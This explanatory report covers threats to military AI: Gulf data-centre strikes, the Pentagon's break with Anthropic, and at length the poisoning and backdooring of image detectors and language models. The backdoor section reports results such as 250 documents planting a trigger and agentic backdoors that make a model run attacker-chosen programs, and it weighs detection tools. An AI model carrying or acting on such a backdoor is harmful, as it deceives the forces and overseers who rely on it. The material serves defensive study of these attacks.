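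Almost no military effect is publicly known, partly because nobody with the facts has disclosed them. AWS hosts Maven, and the US military uses Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, but that doesn't show that either runs in the Gulf. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that an AWS spokesperson didn't directly answer whether the three sites handled American government or military work, and that the Pentagon did not immediately respond. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps all classified and sensitive government operations in the United States, though the Gulf sites could have held contractors' data.

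American forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days of the war, and the drones hit the data centres early in that period. Any loss of military computing was therefore too small, or too easy to replace, to stop the campaign. A smaller effect, such as a contractor losing a week's maintenance records, would not show up in the number of targets.

### From outage to permanent loss

Iran attacked again a month later, striking an AWS facility in Bahrain on 1 April, a day after it threatened American technology companies in the region. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire. News On AIR (2026) includes Amazon among 18 companies that Iran had declared legitimate targets, but Gizmodo's *Amazon Facilities in Bahrain Hit Again as Iran Follows Through on Threat* reports that Amazon was not on the initial list. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026)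 reports that on 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

A day later, the Guards threatened a site built specifically for AI. According to Small Wars Journal, a general published a video with satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi and said Iran would strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants.

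AWS's recovery estimates grew worse. In April an internal memo reportedly described several zones as "hard down", meaning completely unavailable, and gave no date for recovery. On 30 April Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). Meanwhile Bahrain had lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline.

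On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Work on the other two UAE zones continued, and AWS said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027. In a statement quoted by Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, AWS said that most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

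So the same drone strikes permanently destroyed the data of customers who had no copy elsewhere, while customers who had one might lose a few days. Bahrain's government had moved about 85 percent of its data to the AWS region there since 2019, according to company publications that DefenseScoop cites. How much it lost depends on how much of that data it had also stored somewhere else.

AWS told customers to move their work to America, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official quoted by Kahn, has suggested that new data centres in the region may need missile defence. Moving the work elsewhere is cheaper than either, but it depends on fibre-optic cables. Gorman warned that few cable routes connect the region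 to the rest of the world, so damage to them could prevent customers from reaching spare computers abroad.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

A military can lose access to an AI model without any physical attack if it has a dispute with the company that makes it. This happened in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude provided Maven's language functions.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were renegotiating a contract from July 2025. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and remove restrictions it had previously accepted on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from any product they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop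 using Claude within six months.

Unlike the victim of a missile strike, the Pentagon still had a working model while officials looked for a new one. Kahn cites press reports that Claude, the old model, helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the war with Iran. After the removal order, CSIS still described Claude as the model behind Maven's language functions.

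If Claude had suddenly become unavailable, Maven would still have drawn its yellow boxes, but officers would have had to do Claude's share of the work by hand, more slowly, during a campaign that was striking hundreds of targets a day.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, blamed the difficulty of replacing Claude on having been "single-threaded on one vendor". Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Michael said that getting another model to work there took far more work than installing it on a public cloud. Palantir says its software is "model-agnostic", meaning it can work with any of several language models. Both can be true, because connecting a new model to Maven's screens may be simple compared with getting it to run securely on a classified network. Staff then have to test whether the assistants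 they built around Claude still give sound answers with the new model.

SpaceX, OpenAI and Google later agreed to supply models for classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement with seven AI companies, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. When CSIS described the dispute that spring, it was still unclear which of the new models, if any, would run in Maven, and Anthropic was challenging the supply chain label in court with mixed results. The six-month deadline in Trump's order suggests that officials expected replacing the model to take months, even though the old one was still running, no computers had been damaged and several rich companies wanted the work. The actual replacement could take more or less time than the deadline allowed.

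### What backups can replace

Copying a finished model is easy. A language model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An army that keeps a copy can run the model again as soon as it finds enough servers, though for a commercial model it also needs the company's permission. However, each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the weights, and Kunertova recommends limiting how many people can access them.

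An army can restore a model from stored weights, but the model will still become less accurate as the battlefield changes. Retraining it requires the training data, which takes up far more space. At one gigabyte an hour, the two million hours of drone footage in Ukraine's OCHI system would fill about 2,000 terabytes, a thousand times as much as the language model. Ukraine could not replace footage of the 2022 battles, even if it bought new disks. Older copies are also worth keeping in case someone has secretly corrupted the newer ones.

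Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. Having several suppliers helps most when they are unlikely to fail together. If two suppliers each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the Pentagon would lose both in only 1 percent of years. If both run their models in the same building, with a 5 percent chance of being destroyed that year, the chance of losing both is at least 5 percent. A second language model would have protected the Pentagon from the effects of its quarrel with Anthropic, but not from a strike on a data centre that hosted both models.

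The Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. RUSI reports that after the first strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included all four. If an enemy is willing to attack every American cloud company within its range, using sites outside that range gives more protection than adding another company.

Kunertova recommends spreading NATO's data centres over a wider area, which would require member states to align their data laws. RUSI identifies a more basic obstacle: most governments don't know in detail which of their critical services depend on which data centres, or where those data centres are. Spare capacity is also hard to find. Justin Copie, who heads a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing for AI already is. An army that plans to rent 5,000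 chips after an attack may find that other customers are using them.

Portable computers could keep some models running near the front. Anduril, a weapons company, sells one called Menace, and its senior vice president Tom Keane told The Washington Times (2026) that it could replace some of the data-centre capacity lost to Iranian strikes. Keane also said that replacing digital assets in the field had proved too hard, which is believable, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Such machines are for inference, so they would not help the army finish training its language model any sooner.

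When no backup works, people have to do the job themselves. Kunertova argues that NATO should rehearse secondary systems for passing on information rather than simply digitize every existing procedure. Rehearsal is important because AI can leave fewer people to take over. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a cell of 20 people using Maven did the work of 2,000. If Maven failed, such a cell could do perhaps a hundredth of that work, and only if its members remembered the old methods. Somebody has to decide in advance which tasks they would do first. A headquarters could test how well it would cope by switching Maven off for a day during an exercise and counting how many targets the staff process and how many they get wrong.

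### Why experts worry more about people than computers

The experts at Kunertova's workshop ranked computing power as the least vulnerable component of military AI and people as the most vulnerable, with data and algorithms in between. Staff can be biased, lose skills or be tricked by personalised phishing messages into giving away access. When asked for the most likely hostile actions, the experts named blinding surveillance sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, damaging undersea cables and spying inside suppliers' laboratories, but not destroying a data centre.

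Kunertova published the ranking on 30 March 2026, four weeks after drones destroyed computing power in the Gulf, and what happened there is consistent with it. Most AWS customers resumed work on other computers, as one would expect if computing power is the easiest component to replace. The break with Anthropic also fits, since a disagreement between people threatened Maven's language functions without any enemy attack on a server. But the ranking is the opinion of a group of experts in an off-the-record discussion. It also gives little indication of how long each kind of damage lasts, and the Bahrain region was still offline in September.

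The ranking is also more convincing for inference than for training. An army can run a finished model in any data centre with suitable chips and adequate security, but far fewer sites can train the largest models, so a training site would be much harder to replace. Even for training, people may be the hardest part to replace. The army in the example can rebuild its centre and restore the drone detector from a backup, but it may have lost the engineers who knew why the detector kept mistaking fuel tankers for missile launchers.

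## What happens when training data or a model is secretly corrupted?

An army can rely on wrong answers for months before it discovers that an attacker has corrupted its training data or model weights, whereas it would quickly notice the loss of a computing centre.

### False labels, planted examples and altered weights

A model learns from the labels in its training data, even when they are wrong. Suppose someone relabels a tenth of the truck pictures in a training set as tanks. The relabeled trucks look like the others, so similar pictures now have contradictory labels, and the model becomes less accurate on trucks in general. An ordinary test will probably reveal the damage, because any picture of a truck can trigger the error.

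A backdoor does narrower damage. The planted examples share a signal that appears almost nowhere else, such as a painted symbol, and the model learns to link that signal to the wrong answer. On pictures without the symbol, it can work as well as it would have without the backdoor. Someone with access to the weights can get a similar result by changing them directly, and inspecting the training data would not reveal the change.

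Take a hypothetical vehicle detector that gives the right answer on 95 percent of 10,000 clean test images, each showing one vehicle. It also has a backdoor that makes it miss every vehicle with a hidden mark. No test image contains the mark, so the testers count 9,500 right answers and 500 ordinary mistakes, exactly as they would for a sound detector. If a share $q$ of the vehicles carries the mark, the share that the detector finds is

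$$A = 0.95\,(1 - q)$$

None of the vehicles in the test are marked, so $q$ is zero. If the enemy marks the 200 of its 1,000 vehicles that it most wants to hide, the detector misses all 200 and finds 760 vehicles in total instead of 950.

A bigger test of the same kind wouldn't help. With 100,000 unmarked images, the testers would know the 95 percent figure more precisely but still know nothing about the mark. Even if ten marked vehicles had been among the original 10,000 images by chance, the score would have dropped only to about 94.9 percent.

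### Deceiving a sound model

An enemy can also cause wrong answers without touching the model. Netting over a tank, a dummy launcher or a false navigation signal changes what the sensors record, so even a sound model gives the wrong answer. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes a simulated attack designed to deceive software that recognises vehicles in radar images, whatever the viewing angle.

| | Effect on the model | Score on clean test images | Repair |
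|---|---|---|---|
| **False labels** | More errors on ordinary images | Falls | Correct the labels and retrain |
| **Backdoor** | Errors when the signal is present | Changes little or not at all | Return to a sound version, or retrain from clean data |
| **Sensor deception** | None | Stays the same | Use other sensors, or retrain on examples of the trick |

The distinction matters most when fixing the model. Retraining on pictures of new netting can fix an uncorrupted detector that fails to recognize it, but retraining on corrupt data reproduces the fault in the new model.

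At the front, a corrupted detector can look identical to a sound one that has been fooled. An officer may have only a photograph of a tank that the detector missed, painted with an odd pattern. The pattern might have confused any detector, or someone might have trained this one to ignore it. Running the photograph through a separately developed detector is a reasonable first check, but a different result wouldn't prove corruption, because two sound models can also have different weaknesses.

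### How few documents are enough?

Language models learn from more web text than people can read, and anyone can publish some of it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to corrupt a model. That would have protected large models, because even a small percentage of their training data is a lot of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether larger models need more poisoned documents to corrupt them. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added to the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a particular phrase to gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size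 wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced nonsense.

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success. The 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. If the attack had needed 0.1 percent, the share in an earlier experiment, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

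Gibberish is fairly harmless, since any officer would notice it. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

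A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later clean training. They trained models to operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made the model run a program of the attacker's choice. They poisoned only the raw web text. When the signal that triggered the backdoor was ordinary text likely to appear on the victim's machine, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. With a rare string of symbols as the signal, it did so on only 10.5 percent.

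Allowing 32 attempts per prompt favors the attacker. If every prompt were equally easy, a model that misbehaved 8 percent of the time would have about a 93 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in 32 attempts. But an attacker may need only one success in software that runs all day on thousands of computers. Ordinary tests of general ability gave no warning either. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent.

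Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the text, roughly 240 times the amount in Souly's 250 documents. Some effect remained when they poisoned only 0.0005 percent, which is close to Souly's amount.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that outsiders could plant text in about 0.13 percent of the documents in a typical web dataset by adding it to other people's pages. Filters that developers already use removed nearly 95 percent of the affected pages that reached them. The 0.13 percent figure is not comparable to Hu's 0.1 percent because it counts documents, and a short addition makes up only a small part of each.

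Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean training, their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the bias and their larger ones less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend: their attack's success rate rose from 13 percent in their smallest model to 93 percent in their largest. The two teams planted different behaviours in models of different sizes, so either trend might not continue in the far larger models that armed forces buy.

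### Vehicles that disappear from the screen

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, created a close laboratory counterpart to the hypothetical detector with a hidden mark. They trained three types of image detector to miss any object with a small blue square on it. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detectors missed 97 to 98 percent of the marked objects. The usual accuracy score on clean images fell by about one point for two of the detectors and by six points for the third, from 50.4 to 44.4. A careful tester would notice a six-point drop but might attribute a one-point drop to chance.

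The mark worked less well in the physical world. In photographs of real traffic signs with a physical mark, detectors missed about 60 to 85 percent of the signs, depending on the detector and the mark's position. Dunnett and colleagues also had to assume an attacker who controls the training process. When they tried earlier methods that only poison the data, the results were unreliable, and adding more poisoned data mostly damaged the detector's ordinary performance.

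In the most directly military experiment, *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO collected 1,456 images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They poisoned part of the training data so that detectors would label anything in a marked image a military truck. With 20 percent of the images poisoned, this worked at most 10 percent of the time. Their highest success rate, 52 percent, required poisoning 40 percent of the images, and the detector's score on clean images fell from 94 to about 72.

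Corrupting training images is a poor method of secret attack if an enemy has to alter two in every five and the first routine test reveals the damage. Many of the errors also occurred on clean images, which suggests that the false labels had simply confused the detector. The image experiments therefore give an army more reason to worry about who can alter its training software and weights than about a few bad pictures in a dataset. They aren't conclusive, because the dataset had only 1,456 images and many of the vehicles in it appear unusually large.

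### From the laboratory to a classified network

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model doesn't show that 250 would be enough for Maven. It comes from models with at most 13 billion weights that had not gone through the later stages of training, and the backdoor only made them produce gibberish. Classified networks also keep most outsiders away from the data. Liezenga and colleagues consider attacks that depend on invisible changes to each image unrealistic in a military setting, because armed forces protect their cameras and files.

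But security on a classified network protects a model only after it is installed there. Commercial language models learn from public web text long before the Pentagon installs them. Military image detectors also often start from public datasets or ready-made models, because building everything from scratch is very slow and sometimes impossible. Any backdoor introduced at that earlier stage would still be in the model's weights when it reached the classified network.

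The signal also has to reach the model. An enemy can paint a mark on its own tank for the other side's drones to film. It has much less control over the text that a language model reads at headquarters, though intelligence staff give such models intercepted messages to analyse.

Web experiments hardly address the danger from insiders. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on hidden backdoors from 2020. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) warns that people with legitimate access can poison data or alter a model without breaking in. It cites press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model. A security clearance makes such a person harder to suspect.

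Some laboratory evidence is also old or simplified. *SAIPAS* relies on radar images of vehicles such as the T-72 tank that American military researchers collected in the 1990s. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of attacks on AI were done in laboratories where researchers had complete control of the data. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes the agency's own test programme, concludes that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

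DARPA planned to spend 24 months in its SABER programme building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and having it attack autonomous vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (DARPA, 2025) specifies a ground vehicle with cameras and laser ranging and a drone with colour and thermal cameras, and requires the team to consider effects on several sensors. This is a much harder test than one using a photograph, because a painted square that is obvious to a colour camera may be invisible to a thermal one.

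### A forecast that is 10 percent too low

Corruption need not involve a hidden signal to do harm. Suppose a division uses 100 tonnes of supplies a day and keeps 300 tonnes in reserve. Someone has altered the forecasting model's training records, so it predicts 90 tonnes a day, and the depot delivers what the model predicts. Units make up the difference from the reserve. With reserve $B$, daily demand $D$ and an error of share $b$, the reserve lasts

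$$T = \frac{B}{bD} = \frac{300}{0.10 \times 100} = 30 \text{ days}$$

For a month, every unit gets everything it asks for. On day 31 the reserve is gone, and the division receives 90 tonnes when it needs 100. An enemy that knows roughly when this will happen can time an attack for the following week.

A supply officer who compares forecasts with actual use could catch this much earlier. If daily use typically varies by 15 tonnes either way, a gap of 10 tonnes on one day could easily be chance. But random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so after nine days it is $15/\sqrt{9} = 5$ tonnes. An average gap of 10 tonnes is twice that, which would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. By then the division has lost 90 tonnes and still has 210.

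The comparison would show the officer that the forecast is too low, but not why, since heavier fighting than last month would produce the same gap as corrupted records. In either case, the officer can raise the orders straight away to protect the division and look for the cause afterwards. The comparison fails if the figure for actual use comes from the same corrupted records, so somebody has to count what is in the depot.

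### Why speed makes corruption worse

Checking a model's output against the real world takes about as long as it ever did, because a patrol still has to reach a hillside and a clerk still has to count crates. Suppose analysts check once a week, and corruption makes 2 percent of a system's recommendations wrong. Staff would receive 7 bad recommendations between checks if the system made 50 a day, and 140 if it made 1,000 a day.

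A corrupted model also repeats the same error on every drone that runs it. If one analyst overlooks a vehicle, a colleague may still see it. But when a headquarters sends a corrupted update to a thousand drones, they all miss the same vehicle, and their agreement makes it seem more certain that the field is empty. Missed targets also leave little evidence. After a false alarm, someone may find an empty barn and complain, but nobody gets an alert about a tank that the detector missed.

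Fast retraining can spread the fault to new models. If engineers save time by letting the current detector label the next batch of pictures, any marked tank it misses is labeled as empty ground in the new training set. The next detector can learn the same error from data the attacker never touched.

Even when staff notice errors, sabotage is only one possible explanation. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Pleasants, a captain in the US Army Reserve, argues that if software were sabotaged to let defective parts through inspection, nothing would distinguish the sabotage from a bug or ordinary model drift. He bases this partly on Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid, not on a known case of a poisoned military model, but experts have reached similar conclusions. Kunertova expects foreign interference to become harder to tell from system failure as these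 systems grow more complex. A government that guesses wrong could blame a rival for its own software fault.

The IARPA programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. A model can learn an accidental shortcut, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow, and an enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a deliberate backdoor. Natural trojans caused false alarms in the programme's tests because software built to find sabotage also flagged models that were only badly trained. Finding a hidden weakness therefore does not prove that someone put it there.

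So far, ordinary faults are also the more likely explanation. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in use outside research, and their methods had found no coordinated attack among the publicly shared models they examined. This is only modestly reassuring, because the same programme showed how easily such methods can miss a backdoor.

### What defences can and cannot show

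Good records of where data came from let an army check whether anyone has changed a file since it was collected. Engineers compute a short digital fingerprint of each file, store it separately and check the file against it later. Pleasants wants defence buyers to demand such a chain of custody for training data and weights. These records can't show that a file was accurate to begin with. If a labeller marked a tank as a truck before the fingerprint was taken, the fingerprint will still match. After an attack, the records can still show which models were trained on the bad data.

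Engineers can also screen the data. AutoDetect, the TNO team's tool, looks for parts of a picture that don't resemble normal photographs. Given one clean and one poisoned picture of military vehicles, it rates the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. Half the pictures in that test had a visible patch. If only a few pictures in a million are poisoned, most of the pictures it flags will be clean, just as most alerts about rare targets are false.

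Tests on new data are good at revealing a general loss of accuracy, provided the new data don't share the training data's flaws. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a model trained on radar images of military vehicles in which the background revealed the type of vehicle. The model scored 99.86 percent on test images with the same flaw and 82.18 percent on clean ones. If an army stores its training and test images together, an attacker could corrupt both, and the model would still get an excellent score.

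Testing a model on new images reveals a backdoor only if the images contain the signal that triggers it, so testers have to search for signals they have never seen. In the IARPA programme, teams tried to tell corrupted models from sound ones. Some looked for unusual patterns in the weights, which was fast but worked poorly on large models. Others worked backwards from a model's wrong answers to the signal that might cause them, which took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach.

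In one round of tests on language models, the best software from each of four teams perfectly separated models with backdoors from those without. Those backdoors worked more than 95 percent of the time. When evaluators tried the same software on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. A backdoor that works only occasionally may be harder to find, and it may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

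Tools that scan object-detection models for backdoors also have gaps. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), one existing scanner works only on backdoors that make the model mistake one specific kind of object for another, and a second works only on one family of detector designs. An army whose scan finds nothing has ruled out some backdoors, but it can't certify that the model is clean.

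Running a second, independent model alongside the first can expose a backdoor without anyone knowing the signal. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 percent of ordinary vehicles, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 1,000 unmarked vehicles they disagree about

$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 95$$

of them. Ten marked vehicles that only the first detector ignores add nine or ten more disagreements. An analyst who just counts disagreements will probably miss the change, whereas one who looks at the pictures may notice that several of the extra ones show the same symbol. The method fails if both detectors grew from the same ready-made model, because both may have inherited the backdoor.

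An army that suspects a model has been corrupted can go back to an earlier version. This works only if that version predates the corruption, which is hard to know without good records. Model drift may also have made a sound version from two months ago too inaccurate to use at the front. Commanders might then prefer to use the corrupted model for vehicles they can check by other means and rely on people for everything else. If the corruption is a backdoor that came with a commercial model, every version the army has used may contain it.

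Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor from a trained model an unsolved problem. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their corrupted detectors on a small set of clean images, 2 to 4 percent of the original number, and in most cases the detectors still missed marked signs more than 40 percent of the time. Training a replacement from clean data is safer if the army can establish which data are clean, but it can take months.

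Replacing a corrupted model doesn't undo what people did with its answers. Staff would have to review footage that the old detector marked as empty, recount the stocks that the old forecast ran down, and remove the old detector's labels from images set aside to train the next one. An army that kept no record of which model version produced which answer would have to recheck every answer.

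## Would attacks on training infrastructure deter a rival or start a war?

Some strategists hope the threat of attacks on training centres could keep the peace between the United States and China. They argue that neither country would try to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI if it expected the other to wreck the project first. Their critics think such threats would make war more likely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

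The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. The debate also refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

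*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with the only superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals could not rely on a promise to use the AI peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the developer lost control of it. So they have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the developer to keep control of the AI.

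The size of the lead matters more than who finishes first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China is unlikely to lose its power if its own AI stays nearly as good as America's. But Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems design their own successors without human researchers, a process they call an intelligence recursion.

A government worried about a rival's AI project would start by spying on it, as intelligence agencies do anyway. If the project looked dangerous, the government could secretly degrade a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and eventually missile strikes on data centres. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from an institute that favours stopping the development of such AI, ranks attacks on targets unrelated to AI as the most extreme step. Each step gives the developer a chance to back down before the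 next.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other could survive an attack and still destroy it. MAIM relies on prevention instead, with a government attacking a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat can therefore work without a guaranteed counterattack, and even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

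To keep the arrangement stable, governments would have to tell each other which projects they would sabotage, agree on the steps of the escalation ladder and allow inspections. They would also have to avoid protecting their training centres too well. If one country could shield its own project and still threaten the other's, only the other would have a reason to hold back. The plan also calls for placing data centres in the countryside, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

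### What a rival can see

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development gives no signal as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Satellite photos can show a new data centre and its power lines, but not what the model inside can do.

AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service. Washington might mistake this for a race towards superintelligence and start sabotaging a project that did not exist. An agency that only counted chips could also miss a real breakthrough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less computing power than leading American ones and surprised senior officials in Washington.

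Better spying would help, but a spy who learns how close a project is to success may also be able to steal its methods. The developer can't tell whether an intruder came to monitor the project or to copy it, so it may respond to both the same way.

Even a well-informed government needs to know what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, since a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves would be an obvious threat. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A government would also struggle to tell when the line had been crossed. If AI does 60 percent of a company's research this year, 70 percent next year and 80 percent the year after, no single day stands out as the time to attack.

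Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because everyone can see a blackout, whereas a company can automate its research without anyone outside noticing.

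Inspections would make the research easier to see, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push governments into accepting them. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat isn't believable until the inspections exist. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor those more easily, but a line there would also hold back harmless and useful AI.

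### Would sabotage do more than delay?

Past sabotage of a well-guarded programme had limited results. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the planning exercises MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects and slowed them down, but never stopped them.

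Missiles could destroy far more, but a country can replace its chips as long as factories keep making them. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and is due to install another million over the next year when an attack destroys 90 percent of its stock. If deliveries continue at a steady rate, it will be back to a million chips in about 11 months and end the year with 1.1 million instead of the planned 2 million. That would seriously set back the project but not end it.

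The government could also give the surviving chips to one developer. If the leading company had 30 percent of the country's chips and the attack destroyed half the total, giving it all the surviving chips would leave it with two-thirds more than it had before. An attacker that wanted a longer delay would have to keep bombing new data centres or destroy chip factories, many of which are in other countries.

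The number of targets an attacker must hit depends on what it is trying to stop. A single training run may depend on one campus, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that such sites are too large and too hot to hide underground easily. An attacker would have to hit far more targets to stop all AI training in a country. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites.

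Cyber sabotage may be getting easier. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, AI models broke into a simulated company network without human help, though nobody was defending the network and the models started with extra access.

A delay might still be worth having. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can check on each other more reliably, and don't claim it can prevent superintelligence for ever. But a threat to delay a project may not persuade anyone to abandon it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response from the research organisation RAND, argued that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a threatened country may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

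Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a developer could give up only the most dangerous method, fully automated research, and keep the rest of its programme. That is a good answer if the rival can tell that the developer has done this and would leave the rest alone. If the rival can't tell, the developer gains little by holding back.

### Retaliation and the fear of falling behind

A saboteur also has to consider how the victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader who believed the threat of such a response might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. American officials who expected that choice would not take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously.

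Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. That is true of their threat, but the victim can still retaliate, and that prospect may deter the saboteur. Their stronger reply to the charge that MAIM is dangerous is that the danger comes from the race itself. A government that feared conquest would attack with or without agreed rules, so clear warnings and small first steps should make war less likely.

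This assumes that governments would attack, and Mazarr sees little sign that they would. American officials believe they are ahead, and most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as building the best model. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no country gains total control all at once. He accepts that a sudden breakthrough could change both governments' minds.

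The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. In a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI could not give a government high confidence of destroying all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The rival can hide launchers, use decoys, disconnect its controls from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb, and no one could test such a strike in advance. If Fearon is right, a government that falls behind has much less reason to start a war.

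But Karl Mueller of RAND writes in the same collection that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. He also suggests that China might be content to let American companies build AGI first and then copy their work. In that case, bombing the companies' laboratories would destroy the research that Chinese spies hoped to steal.

Interest in intervention extends beyond defenders of MAIM. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the report as suggesting military strikes and notes that critics called the idea reckless. But the CNAS report also concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which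 weakens the case for using military strikes to prevent it.

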